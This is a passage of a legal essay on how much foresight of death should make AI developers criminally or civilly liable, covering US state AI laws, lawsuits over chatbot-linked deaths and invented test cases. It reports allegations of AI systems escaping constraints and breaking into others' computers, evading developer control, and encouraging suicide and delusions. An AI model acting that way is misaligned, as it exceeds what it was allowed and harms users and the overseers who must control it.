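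The criminal law also punishes gross negligence, and a company that releases a powerful model without the tests any reasonable developer would run may be grossly negligent. Ignorance of the danger would reduce the possible charge from murder to manslaughter, but executives could still go to prison if a death resulted and the other requirements were met. As *Cittadini* shows, the Crown would still have to prove that better checks would have made a difference.

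Legislation can also stop ignorance from being an officer's safest policy by imposing duties to learn about dangers and report them. Section 27 of the Work Health and Safety Act requires company officers to keep their knowledge of safety matters up to date and to ensure that the business has ways of receiving and considering information about hazards. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and other AI laws require companies to report some dangers and incidents.

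Mandatory testing works best if the law specifies who must read the results. Otherwise a company could run every required test and file the reports without its directors learning what they found. If a named executive had to review the findings and sign the decision to release the model, that person's knowledge would be much easier to prove. But an executive who reads a report predicting deaths and honestly thinks it is wrong does not foresee that death is probable, though a jury might doubt that the executive really thought so.

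## What thresholds do AI laws, bills and lawsuits use?

The main American laws on advanced AI apply to risks that are "foreseeable and material". This requires a much lower likelihood than the New South Wales murder test, and the developer need not have noticed the risk. But these laws concern disasters that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and a developer breaks them by failing to publish, report or follow its safety plans, not by causing a death. Someone who sues over a single death normally claims negligence or a defective product, and neither claim requires proof that anyone at the company thought a death was likely.

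### More than 50 people

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a serious crime if a human did it. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

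The Act does not define "foreseeable" or "material". Lawyers usually call a risk foreseeable if a reasonable person would have anticipated it, and material if it is big enough to affect a decision. A developer that sees a 2 per cent chance of its model helping someone to kill 200 people with nerve gas would almost certainly have to treat the risk as catastrophic under the Act, but it would not foresee death as probable under *Crabbe*.

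The casualty figure, by contrast, narrows the definition. A chatbot that will almost certainly help to kill one person a month poses no catastrophic risk under SB 53, because the deaths do not arise from a single incident. The definition also leaves out risks from information publicly available in similar form elsewhere. Even if the Act had been in force in June 2025, it would not have required OpenAI to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter, because a shooting by a human user is not a listed kind of incident, however many people die.

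The serious crimes listed in SB 53 include murder. SB 53 leaves open whether a court would have to decide what an AI agent intended or foresaw, or would ignore the mental element and consider only what the agent did. In either case, the developer's own state of mind is irrelevant to whether the risk was catastrophic.

SB 53 requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, publish summaries of their risk assessments, and report serious incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The Act does not directly forbid any developer to release a catastrophically risky model, so a company could obey it, cause a catastrophe and owe no penalty under it, though the company would still be subject to other laws.

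Some of the Act's other duties have lower thresholds. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and one person dies, the developer must report the incident within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk is a violation unless it was both reasonable and made in good faith. An executive who carelessly but honestly calls a risk "very low" could therefore put the company in breach, although the same honest belief would be a good defence to reckless murder.

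SB 53 could also affect a murder case indirectly. It requires large developers to let their safety staff report serious dangers anonymously, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone a report accuses. This makes it harder for senior people, whose knowledge can count as the company's, to say they never saw a warning.

### New York and "a probable consequence"

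New York's legislature originally chose wording much closer to the New South Wales test. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, applied to harms that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did $1 billion of damage. If a human used the model to inflict the harm, the harm counted as a result of the developer's activities only if those activities were a substantial factor in it, the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced it, and the human's conduct was "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of the developer's activities.

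The clause's likeness to *Crabbe* is partly superficial, because *Crabbe* depends on what the accused actually foresaw, whereas a New York court would have considered what a reasonable developer could foresee. The clause is closer to the Queensland provision in *Darkan*, under which an accomplice can be guilty of a probable crime that she never thought of. The New York clause also required the misuse to be probable, not the deaths.

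The New York clause was much harsher on causation than *Burns*. In *Burns*, the High Court refused to treat a supplier as the cause of a buyer's free choice merely because the choice was predictable. Predictability was one of the things that would have made the developer responsible under the clause.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes New York's standard as narrower than California's. That is true of the likelihood required, but the original RAISE Act also prohibited large developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 53 allows such releases.

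Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she thought it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They take effect on 1 January 2027 and remove both the "probable consequence" clause and the ban on unreasonably risky releases.

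New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the replacement, which copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Victims cannot sue under the Act, and a developer can still argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

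New York's reporting rule is stricter than California's. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred, even if nobody has yet drawn that conclusion. If a chemist, a product manager and a reviewer each know part of a danger, their separate knowledge would not amount to foresight of a probable death, but a court could well decide that the company had learned enough to start the 72 hours.

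### The Illinois shield

The Illinois General Assembly's bill *SB3444* would have protected a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" caused by its model if the developer "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The developer could have met the publication requirement by agreeing to follow the European Union's safety rules or by making an agreement with a government agency.

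Under most laws, a victim or prosecutor can hold someone responsible only once a threshold is met. Here, meeting the threshold would have limited the developer's liability. To recover compensation, people injured in a disaster would have had to prove intention or recklessness, not just carelessness. Illinois's Criminal Code defines recklessness much as the Model Penal Code does. If courts had used that definition, victims would have had to show that the developer was aware of a substantial risk, though not that it thought the disaster probable.

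Because the shield covered only critical harms, the family of one poisoned housemate could still have sued for negligence, but the families of people killed in a mass poisoning would have had no such claim. It is hard to see why a company should owe less care as the number of possible victims rises. The risk that one disaster might bankrupt a developer is a reason for compulsory insurance or a limit on damages as much as for immunity.

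PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* reports that OpenAI supported the bill, which State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February 2026. Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026) quotes an opponent, Scott Wisor of the Secure AI project, who said that 90 per cent of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. That figure probably overstates opposition to this bill, because the exemption it offered had conditions. But Wisor was right that the bill had little chance of passing. The Senate sent it back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless legislators revive it.

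Illinois did pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). It requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks and pay for independent audits every year, which goes further than California's or New York's laws.

### Proposals in Florida and Washington

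Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* describes new penalties that Florida's Attorney General, James Uthmeier, proposed in September 2026 while his criminal investigation of OpenAI continued. Companies whose chatbots "participate in criminal activity" would face heavy fines, payments to victims and supervision by a monitor. This still appears to be a proposal.

The threshold would depend on what "participate" means. If a chatbot counts as participating whenever a criminal uses one of its answers, a company could be guilty even if nobody there foresaw a crime. If prosecutors had to prove that managers knew about the crime and meant to help, the new offence would add little to Florida's existing law on accomplices. Legislators could also choose an intermediate standard, such as failure to act on repeated warnings. Any of these versions could cover a single death,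 unlike the statutes on catastrophic risk.

At the federal level, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, an October 2026 report by The Next Web, the government would first have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Nobody's past knowledge would matter, because the purpose would be to prevent a disaster rather than punish anyone for it. But "imminent" describes when something may happen, not how likely it is. The test might therefore miss a model that would probably cause a catastrophe in two years, yet cover one with a small chance of causing a catastrophe next week. The test OpenAI used before Tumbler Ridge to decide whether to contact the police had the same weakness.

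Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic said it would rewrite that part because it was not precise enough. The final wording could determine whether state laws like California's and New York's remain in force.

### Defective software in Europe

Under the European Union's new Product Liability Directive, a maker can be liable without foreseeing the harm. Directive 2024/2853 replaces rules from 1985 and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person, or the family of someone who died, must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless or knew about the defect.

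A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The Directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. When a court judges the safety of software, it must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the software and how any ability to learn after release affects its safety. A maker that still controls its software can also be liable for a defect that comes from an update or from the lack of an update needed for safety.

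This would make some AI cases much easier. The Directive's introductory notes explain that foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, and they mention the behaviour of children. A company would struggle to argue that it had not expected unhappy teenagers to confide in its chatbot. But if a user deliberately poisoned a housemate with the chatbot's help, the company would argue that people are not entitled to expect a product to be safe when someone uses it to commit murder.

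The company would also argue that a chatbot's answer is like a recipe in an e-book. The same notes exclude information, including the text of an e-book, from the definition of a product, so a reader who follows a dangerous recipe in one cannot sue under the Directive. The family would reply that their complaint is about the software that produced the answer and its missing safeguards. European courts will have to choose between these descriptions.

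Makers keep a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge at the time, although member states can restrict it. The defence depends on what was discoverable, so a developer that skipped an obvious test cannot rely on its own ignorance. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and the product's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. If a defect and a third person's act both caused the harm, the third person's part does not reduce the maker's liability to the victim. That is much less favourable to developers than *Burns*, although the family would still have to establish that the defect was a cause.

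### What Australia has instead

Australia already has a similar rule. Under the Australian Consumer Law, a manufacturer must compensate people injured by its goods if the goods are less safe than "persons generally are entitled to expect", and "goods" includes computer software. The manufacturer is liable whether or not it knew of the defect, unless nobody could have discovered the defect when it supplied the goods. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers would probably argue that the rule does not apply because it supplies a service, not goods.

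The Australian government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relies mainly on existing laws instead of a general AI Act. The government had already promised a digital duty of care for online platforms and was consulting on the details in late 2025. Delia Rickard, who reviewed the Online Safety Act for the government, had recommended that platforms take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harms, with penalties of up to the greater of $50 million and 5 per cent of worldwide turnover. Under that model, a regulator could act before anybody died and would not have to prove that a death was probable. Whether the duty covered a chatbot would depend on how Parliament defined a platform.

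Since March 2026, industry codes under Australia's Online Safety Act have required companies that offer AI companions to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm. The eSafety Commissioner enforces the codes, and a company can breach them even if nobody dies.

The table sets these measures beside the New South Wales murder test.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Likelihood required | Must the developer have known? | Casualties | Who enforces it |
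|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless murder (NSW) | In force | Death probable | Yes | One death | The Crown |
| SB 53 (California) | In force | "Foreseeable and material" risk | No | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Attorney General |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | "Foreseeable and material" risk | No | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | Attorney General; a state office handles filings |
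| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Stalled in committee | Probably a substantial risk | Yes, unless it acted intentionally | Large disasters only | People suing for compensation |
| Corporate penalties (Florida) | Proposal | Depends on the wording | Depends on the wording | Potentially one victim | Prosecutors |
| Anthropic's federal draft | Under revision in October | "Imminent" catastrophic risk | No | Catastrophes | Federal government, through a court |
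| Product Liability Directive (EU) | Covers products marketed after 9 December | None; the product must be defective | No | One injury is enough | Injured people and their families |
| Defective goods (Australia) | In force | None; the goods must be unsafe | No | One injury is enough | Injured people and their families |

### What "foreseeable" means in negligence

In a 1916 civil case, an American judge used almost the same words that the High Court later used for murder. Donald MacPherson was hurt when a wooden wheel on his Buick collapsed, and he sued the manufacturer although he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo allowed the claim, but wrote that a manufacturer owes a duty to someone in MacPherson's position only if it knows of a danger "not merely possible, but probable".

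Modern negligence law sets a much lower threshold. The leading Australian case is *Wyong Shire Council v Shirt* (1980). A water-skier took a "deep water" sign to mean the water around it was deep, fell in the shallows and was paralysed. Justice Mason said a risk is foreseeable unless it is "far-fetched or fanciful", and that even a very unlikely injury can be plainly foreseeable. New South Wales has since raised the threshold slightly, to a risk that is "not insignificant".

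A defendant is not liable just because a risk was foreseeable. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), a cricket ball flew out of an English ground and hit a woman in the street. Players had hit balls out of the ground about six times in 30 years, so the club could foresee that it would happen again. But the House of Lords decided the chance of hitting someone was too small to require further precautions.

American judges sometimes express this comparison as a formula. A defendant is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose the agent that controls a factory's ventilation has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a worker this year, and a court values that loss at $10 million. Then P × L is $1,000, so a company that refuses to install a $200 alarm is negligent, even though no court would call a 1 in 10,000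 chance of death probable.

Negligence also requires less specific foresight. It is enough that a reasonable developer would have foreseen an injury of the same general kind. The company may be negligent even if none of its engineers imagined that the agent would turn off the fans, as long as a careful engineer would have.

### When nobody can predict the agent

*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* (Abungu, 2026) examines how foreseeability would apply to AI agents that injure people in the United States. American courts consider foreseeability at three stages, and a claim can fail at any of them. A judge decides whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, and a jury usually decides whether the defendant was careless and whether the injury was too remote from that carelessness.

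Abungu gives the example of a hospital that lets an agent schedule operations. The agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list, and the patient dies. The family would say that anyone could foresee a scheduling agent making a dangerous mistake. The developer would describe the event in far more detail, as a strange interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data that no one could have predicted. Both descriptions are true. The more detail a court requires, the less foreseeable the death becomes, and when an agent finds unexpected ways to do its work, the developer has plenty of detail to cite.

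Other scholars have concluded that the ordinary rules may not work for such systems. Yavar Bathaee, whom Abungu discusses, argued that if a model's developers cannot foresee what it will do, we can hardly expect a reasonable person to. Abungu replies that developers partly cause this unpredictability themselves. They choose large neural networks over simpler systems that people can understand, because the networks perform better, and they choose to let agents act without step-by-step instructions. He calls these "abstraction choices" and thinks it unfair for developers to escape liability because of unpredictability they built in.

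Abungu would change only the first stage. Some states, including Arizona and Wisconsin, no longer consider foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, so they need no reform. In others, such as New York, judges look closely at the facts of each case and can dismiss a claim before a jury hears it. He would have judges in those states treat any personal injury from an agent's misuse, misalignment (pursuing something its developer or user did not want) or malfunction as foreseeable. The developer could still persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care or that the injury was too remote.

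The argument is strongest when a safer design was available. If a developer sold a hospital an unpredictable agent for scheduling when a simple program with fixed rules would have worked, it should have to explain why. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot, because no decision tree or list of rules can do what a chatbot does. The developer can only release an unpredictable product or release nothing, so a court would have to decide whether releasing it was reasonable at all. Abungu's proposed category is also so broad that it would cover almost any injury. Foreseeability would therefore rule out almost none of these cases at the first stage, though he would say that this is the intention.

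None of this would help a prosecutor prove reckless murder. An engineer who says "we have no idea what it will do" may be admitting that the company took an unreasonable risk, but she also denies that she expected anyone to die. Unpredictability is therefore a good defence to murder, even if Abungu is right that it should be a poor defence to negligence.

### The lawsuits over deaths

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI over his death in a San Francisco court in August 2025. Ayanian's *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* lists the main legal theories in this and similar cases as strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death. Relatives can bring a wrongful death claim when someone's wrongdoing kills a family member. Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, and that their son used the exact suicide method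 it had described to him. Under strict product liability, if they prove that a defect caused his death, they need not prove that OpenAI foresaw it. OpenAI denies that it caused the death and says that he misused ChatGPT.

The family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, filed a similar suit in Los Angeles in November 2025. They allege that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide, and that it sent him an approving farewell on the morning he died.

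The case most like the poisoned housemate's concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. Her estate sued OpenAI that December, and a second suit followed in federal court in California later that month. The claimants allege that ChatGPT encouraged his delusions, including that his mother was plotting against him. If that is true, *Burns* would protect OpenAI less in New South Wales than if a sane man had planned a murder. The American courts will consider whether ChatGPT was a substantial factor in the deaths, which is close to the Australian test of causation, but the claimants do not have to prove it beyond reasonable doubt.

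Many of these claims could depend on whether a chatbot is a product. Ayanian thinks it is unclear whether strict liability will apply, because courts have usually treated software as a service. He supports this with a 1984 tax case about programs on punched cards, which offers little guidance on ChatGPT. Abungu thinks courts are becoming more willing to treat AI systems as products, and cites *Garcia v Character Technologies*.

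Megan Garcia brought that case after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. She alleged that he had become dependent on a chatbot character in the company's app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed and accepted that the app could be a product, at least for claims about its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The judge had to assume Garcia's allegations were true, so the ruling did not decide whether the company was responsible. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

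The company's knowledge matters again if a family seeks punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. California allows them for malice, which includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. In *Taylor v Superior Court* (1979), a drunk-driving case, the California Supreme Court said that the defendant must have been aware of the "probable dangerous consequences" of his conduct. If the defendant is a company, an officer, director or managing agent must have acted with malice or approved of it. This test is close to the one for reckless murder in New South Wales, and it is similarly difficult to find a sufficiently senior person who meets it. However, in California the probable consequences need only be dangerous, not fatal. A family might therefore win compensation without proving what anyone knew, but have to prove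 awareness of a probable danger to win punitive damages in the same lawsuit.

### Suits to stop development

Florida's civil suit against OpenAI does not depend on proving who caused a death. Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) records that Attorney General James Uthmeier sued the company and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026 over alleged unfair and deceptive trade practices. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* alleges that the company "knowingly released" ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal warnings. Florida's consumer law sets a lower threshold, allowing the state to obtain penalties if a business knew *or should have known* that its conduct was unfair or deceptive.

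The case spent part of the summer in federal court, until a judge decided that the court had no jurisdiction and returned it to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports that the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing models without guardrails from an independent third party and from offering ChatGPT to minors. The court appears not to have ruled on the request.

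Part of Uthmeier's argument would not help to prove murder. Sutton (2026), in *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*, reports that he relies on incidents in which OpenAI's systems allegedly escaped their constraints and broke into other organisations' computers, sometimes without the company's knowledge. A company that did not know what its systems were doing could not have foreseen that they would probably kill someone. But a judge deciding whether to grant an injunction must consider future harm, and a company that cannot tell what its systems are doing may be less able to prevent it.

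On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofit organisations sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking to block further development of the most advanced models. The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and on warnings by the companies' leaders that AI could threaten humanity, according to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, a report in Claims Journal.

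Those laws do not require proof that a company intended any harm or thought it probable. An executive's 25 per cent estimate of disaster could therefore be useful evidence that the business is unfair, even though it would not show that he expected his next model to kill anyone. The nonprofits' problem is that a private claimant under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property because of the practice it complains about, and a catastrophe that has not yet happened has caused no such loss.

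## Which threshold should apply to AI developers?

No single threshold suits every purpose of the law. Foresight of a probable death is a good test for murder, but it does not cover a developer that knowingly takes a small, pointless risk of killing thousands. A lower threshold suits serious offences short of murder, provided the prosecution must also prove the risk was unjustified. Bereaved families should be able to get compensation without proving that anyone at the company knew of the danger, and regulators should be able to act before anyone dies.

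### Four cases

In the four invented cases below, a court has already decided that the developer caused the deaths and that its executives' knowledge counts as its own. In New South Wales both points would often be in dispute, and under *Burns* a responsible adult's choice to kill might be enough to end a case. Setting those disputes aside makes the threshold's effect easier to see.

An everyday chatbot has a billion users. As in the earlier calculation, each person's use carries a tiny risk, but the developer expects about ten deaths a year. The developer has adopted every safeguard it could find that would not make the chatbot much less useful, and the benefits are clearly large.

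Suppose a flagged user spends a week asking a chatbot about the guards and exits at a railway station he plans to attack. A reviewer passes the conversations to the head of safety, who estimates a one-in-four chance of a fatal attack. She could suspend the account in a minute but leaves it open until a policy meeting the following week. The chatbot keeps answering, and the user kills two people at the station.

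A chatbot has a feature called "Quick answers" that stops it from asking follow-up questions. Over six months, three hospitals each report that a patient died after the chatbot recommended a dose without asking what other medicines the patient took. The company's executives doubt that the feature was to blame. They could easily switch it off for medical questions alone, but they keep it on because customers like it, and a fourth patient dies.

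In the last case, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own computer, and nobody can recall the copies. The developer's tests could not rule out that the model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and its executives think publication creates a 2 per cent chance of an attack that would kill 20,000 people. Hospitals and researchers want the model, so the executives publish it anyway, and an attack follows.

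The table applies the thresholds to these cases. "Yes" means that the developer would be guilty or liable. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of flying rubble from a neighbour's dynamite and a bite from a neighbour's pet tiger.

| Case | Knew that death was probable | Knew that death was possible, and the risk was unjustified | Negligence | Strict liability |
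|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chatbot | Uncertain | No | No | Yes |
| Flagged user | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Quick answers | Uncertain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Downloadable weights | No | Uncertain | Uncertain | Yes |

Whether the developer of the everyday chatbot foresaw a probable death depends on whether a court would add up the risks to all its users. Even then, the developer could argue that the chatbot's benefits gave it a lawful justification. Acquittal seems much more likely than conviction.

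The head of safety thought the flagged user had a one in four chance of killing somebody. Some jurors would say that such an attack "could well happen", but she thought it three times as likely that nobody would die, so it is hard to say that she expected a death. No court has said whether a 25 per cent chance is enough.

With quick answers, the outcome depends on whether the executives believed the hospitals' reports. If they honestly thought the three deaths were coincidences, they did not foresee a fourth. If they believed the reports, a fourth death must have seemed likely, though they could not have known who would die. The prosecution would again have to add up risks across many users, but the developer would have no good justification.

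The downloadable weights involve a different kind of uncertainty. A 2 per cent chance plainly falls short of probable, so the developer is not guilty of murder. Under the middle threshold, the court would have to decide whether the model's benefits to medicine and research justified the risk, which amounts to an average of 400 deaths (2 per cent of 20,000). It would also consider whether the developer could have made the model safer before publishing it.

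A negligence claim over the weights would raise the same questions, plus another about deliberate misuse. According to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024), American courts now tend to excuse a defendant if somebody else's misuse of its product was unforeseeable. AI companies have warned of serious misuse so often that they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But some courts have protected gun makers from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. They might protect AI developers for the same reason.

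The deadliest of the four cases is therefore the only one in which the developer has a clear defence to murder.

### Why murder should require a probable death

One argument for keeping the existing test is that the name of a crime should match the offender's blame. If the head of safety were guilty of murder, she would be guilty of the same crime as the man who attacked the station. She behaved badly, but she did not want anyone to die and thought that probably nobody would. Most people would see an important difference between them, and a lighter sentence would not remove the stigma of a murder conviction.

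The best reply is that the existing label doesn't match blame well either. The executives who published the weights accepted a 2 per cent chance of killing 20,000 people. If they did it only to embarrass a competitor, many people would think them worse than a man who means only to break someone's jaw in a fight but kills him, yet only the man in the fight is a murderer in New South Wales. This is a strong reply, but it shows that the law needs a serious offence for people like these executives, not that the offence has to be murder. Parliament created industrial manslaughter without changing the definition of murder, and it could do the same with an offence of recklessly risking a catastrophe.

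A second argument is fair warning, the principle that people should be able to tell in advance whether they are about to commit a crime. Justice Bell relied on it in the High Court of Australia's *Aubrey* decision. She agreed with her colleagues about foresight but dissented when they abandoned an old rule about what counts as inflicting harm. "Certainty is an important value in the criminal law," she wrote, and it matters even if knowing the law would not have changed what the defendant did.

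Critics can rightly answer that "probable" gives poor warning, since no lawyer could have told the head of safety whether 25 per cent was too high. But a test of unjustified risk would be even harder to apply in advance, because people disagree widely about which risks are worth taking. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept up to a 2 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction, because he hopes that AI will save humanity from other dangers. Others would call that monstrous. A developer can at least ask its staff whether they expect somebody to die, and stop if they say yes, which is much easier than predicting what 12 jurors will think of its reasons after a disaster.

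The existing test also protects useful but risky work. An engineer who builds a model to help doctors diagnose rare diseases knows that a wrong diagnosis could kill. If that knowledge were enough for a murder charge, she might sensibly choose another career. A company can insure against compensation claims, but she cannot insure against life in prison, and she would receive only a tiny part of the benefit her work brings to patients.

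One objection is that the law already protects useful work by other means. The defence of lawful justification, which protects the surgeon in *Crabbe*, could also protect the engineer under a lower threshold. But she would have to rely on it at a murder trial, perhaps years after the death and in front of jurors who had just heard from the patient's family. Under the existing test, she would probably never be charged. A high threshold therefore helps protect her from prosecution as well as conviction, but it also protects people whose work was not worth the risk.

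### The case for a lower threshold

Under the murder test, someone can risk a terrible outcome for almost no benefit and still not be guilty of murder. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who reaches a rising bridge and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. No sane passenger would agree. If the driver jumped without asking and the car fell into the canal, he would not be guilty of reckless murder, because he thought the jump would almost certainly succeed. The jump would be even harder to justify with a full bus.

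Summers and Coronado (2023), in *On Defining “Killer AI”*, suggest a threshold that depends on the severity of the harm. They would count the separate human decisions needed to turn a system's output into an injury. If only one is needed, the system is directly responsible. The worse the potential harm, the more decisions it would take to clear the system of responsibility. Their example is an experiment in which researchers reversed the purpose of a drug-discovery program and it proposed 40,000 possible chemical weapons in six hours. Someone would still have to make a weapon and use it, but because so many people could die, those two decisions might not be enough to clear the program.

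Demanding more care when more people could die is sensible, but counting decisions is a poor way to do it. Summers and Coronado admit that one can divide a step such as making a weapon into ever smaller ones, and they try to prevent this by treating actions as separate only if one has to follow another. Even with that rule, the number of steps is little help in judging how likely the attack was or whether the developer could have prevented it.

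A stronger objection to punishing people for severe but unlikely disasters is that nobody can measure the chances. The executives' 2 per cent was a guess. Experts at their trial might honestly put the figure at 5 per cent or 0.01 per cent, and the prosecution would have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Häggström himself says that no reliable estimates exist for the release of new AI models. But a court would not always need an exact figure, because if the company could have removed most of the danger cheaply, it should have done so whether the chance was 5 per cent or 0.1 per cent.

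Another argument for a lower threshold is that the victims never agreed to take the risk. The taxi driver asked his passengers, but the people at the railway station had probably never used the chatbot that helped their killer. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil 2025) points out that customers who dislike a dangerous product can go to a competitor, while bystanders have no such influence over the companies that endanger them.

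Häggström argues that if everybody had a veto, nobody could build a dam or an airport and most technological progress would stop, but that without a veto some people will bear risks they never accepted. He concludes that companies need democratic consent to develop very powerful AI, which voters could give only in well-informed elections fought largely over AI risk. A lack of individual consent therefore cannot make every risk a crime. It is still a good reason to require a larger benefit before imposing the risk, especially when the benefit goes to other people.

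The best argument for a lower threshold concerns risks that a company can reduce with little sacrifice. The executives who kept quick answers would have lost almost nothing by switching the feature off for medical questions. It hardly matters whether they thought another death likely or only possible, because they had no good reason to accept either risk.

Companies may reply that every precaution looks cheap after a death. A large developer could take thousands of such precautions, but it might never finish a product if it took them all. This is a fair point about dangers that nobody had noticed, but it does not help executives who have three reports about one feature and a simple way to fix it.

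### Why the risk must also be unjustified

If awareness of a possible death were enough for guilt, almost every manufacturer would be guilty whenever its product killed someone. A company that sells ladders knows that customers may fall, and makers of painkillers, bicycles and kitchen knives know of similar dangers. The developer of the everyday chatbot would be guilty along with the people who kept quick answers, even though the developer had taken every reasonable precaution. A careful company could avoid the crime only by closing down or by taking care not to learn about dangers, and prosecutors would have to decide which of thousands of technically guilty companies deserved a trial.

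Requiring the risk to be unjustified solves most of this problem. The ladder company is innocent because ladders are useful and it cannot make one that nobody will ever fall from. It would be guilty if it knowingly sold ladders with cracked rungs. English law is similar. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Recklessness in other jurisdictions*, English courts ask whether it was reasonable for the accused to take the risk in the circumstances, and do not require any particular likelihood of harm.

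Figures from Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, show how a court might weigh the cost of a safeguard. He imagines a developer that could cause a disaster with damages of $200 billion. If each death counts as $10 million, that is 20,000 deaths, the same number as in the case of the downloadable weights. The developer can choose between three levels of protection. (With downloadable weights, these would have to be measures that users could not easily undo, such as leaving dangerous biology out of the training data.)

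| Protection | Total cost | Chance of disaster | Average deaths | Extra cost for each further death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | 400 | n/a |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | 200 | $50,000 |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | 100 | $400,000 |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | 20 | About $1.9 million |

The advanced level, for example, costs an additional $40 million and prevents 100 additional deaths on average, which is $400,000 per death prevented. Each level is worth buying if a life is valued at $10 million. A developer that chose the basic level to save money would leave a 1 per cent chance of disaster. That is far from probable, but a jury could reasonably find the risk unjustified, since another $190 million would have removed nine-tenths of it.

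Even at the comprehensive level, the expected number of deaths is 20. Whether the developer should publish the weights at all then depends on their benefits. That is much harder to calculate than the price of a safeguard, because it requires weighing deaths against faster research, better diagnoses and many smaller benefits. A prosecutor would therefore have a stronger case against a developer that skipped an obvious precaution than against one that took every precaution and published a dangerous model for a serious reason.

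A real developer would not have such precise figures, and its engineers might not know whether a safeguard halves the risk or does nothing. For a criminal offence, it would be fair to judge the developer on what it knew at the time. The prosecution should have to prove that the executives knew of the danger and of the facts that made it unjustified, such as the existence of a cheap safeguard. It should not have to prove that they believed the danger was unjustified, because executives who overrated their own products could then escape conviction.

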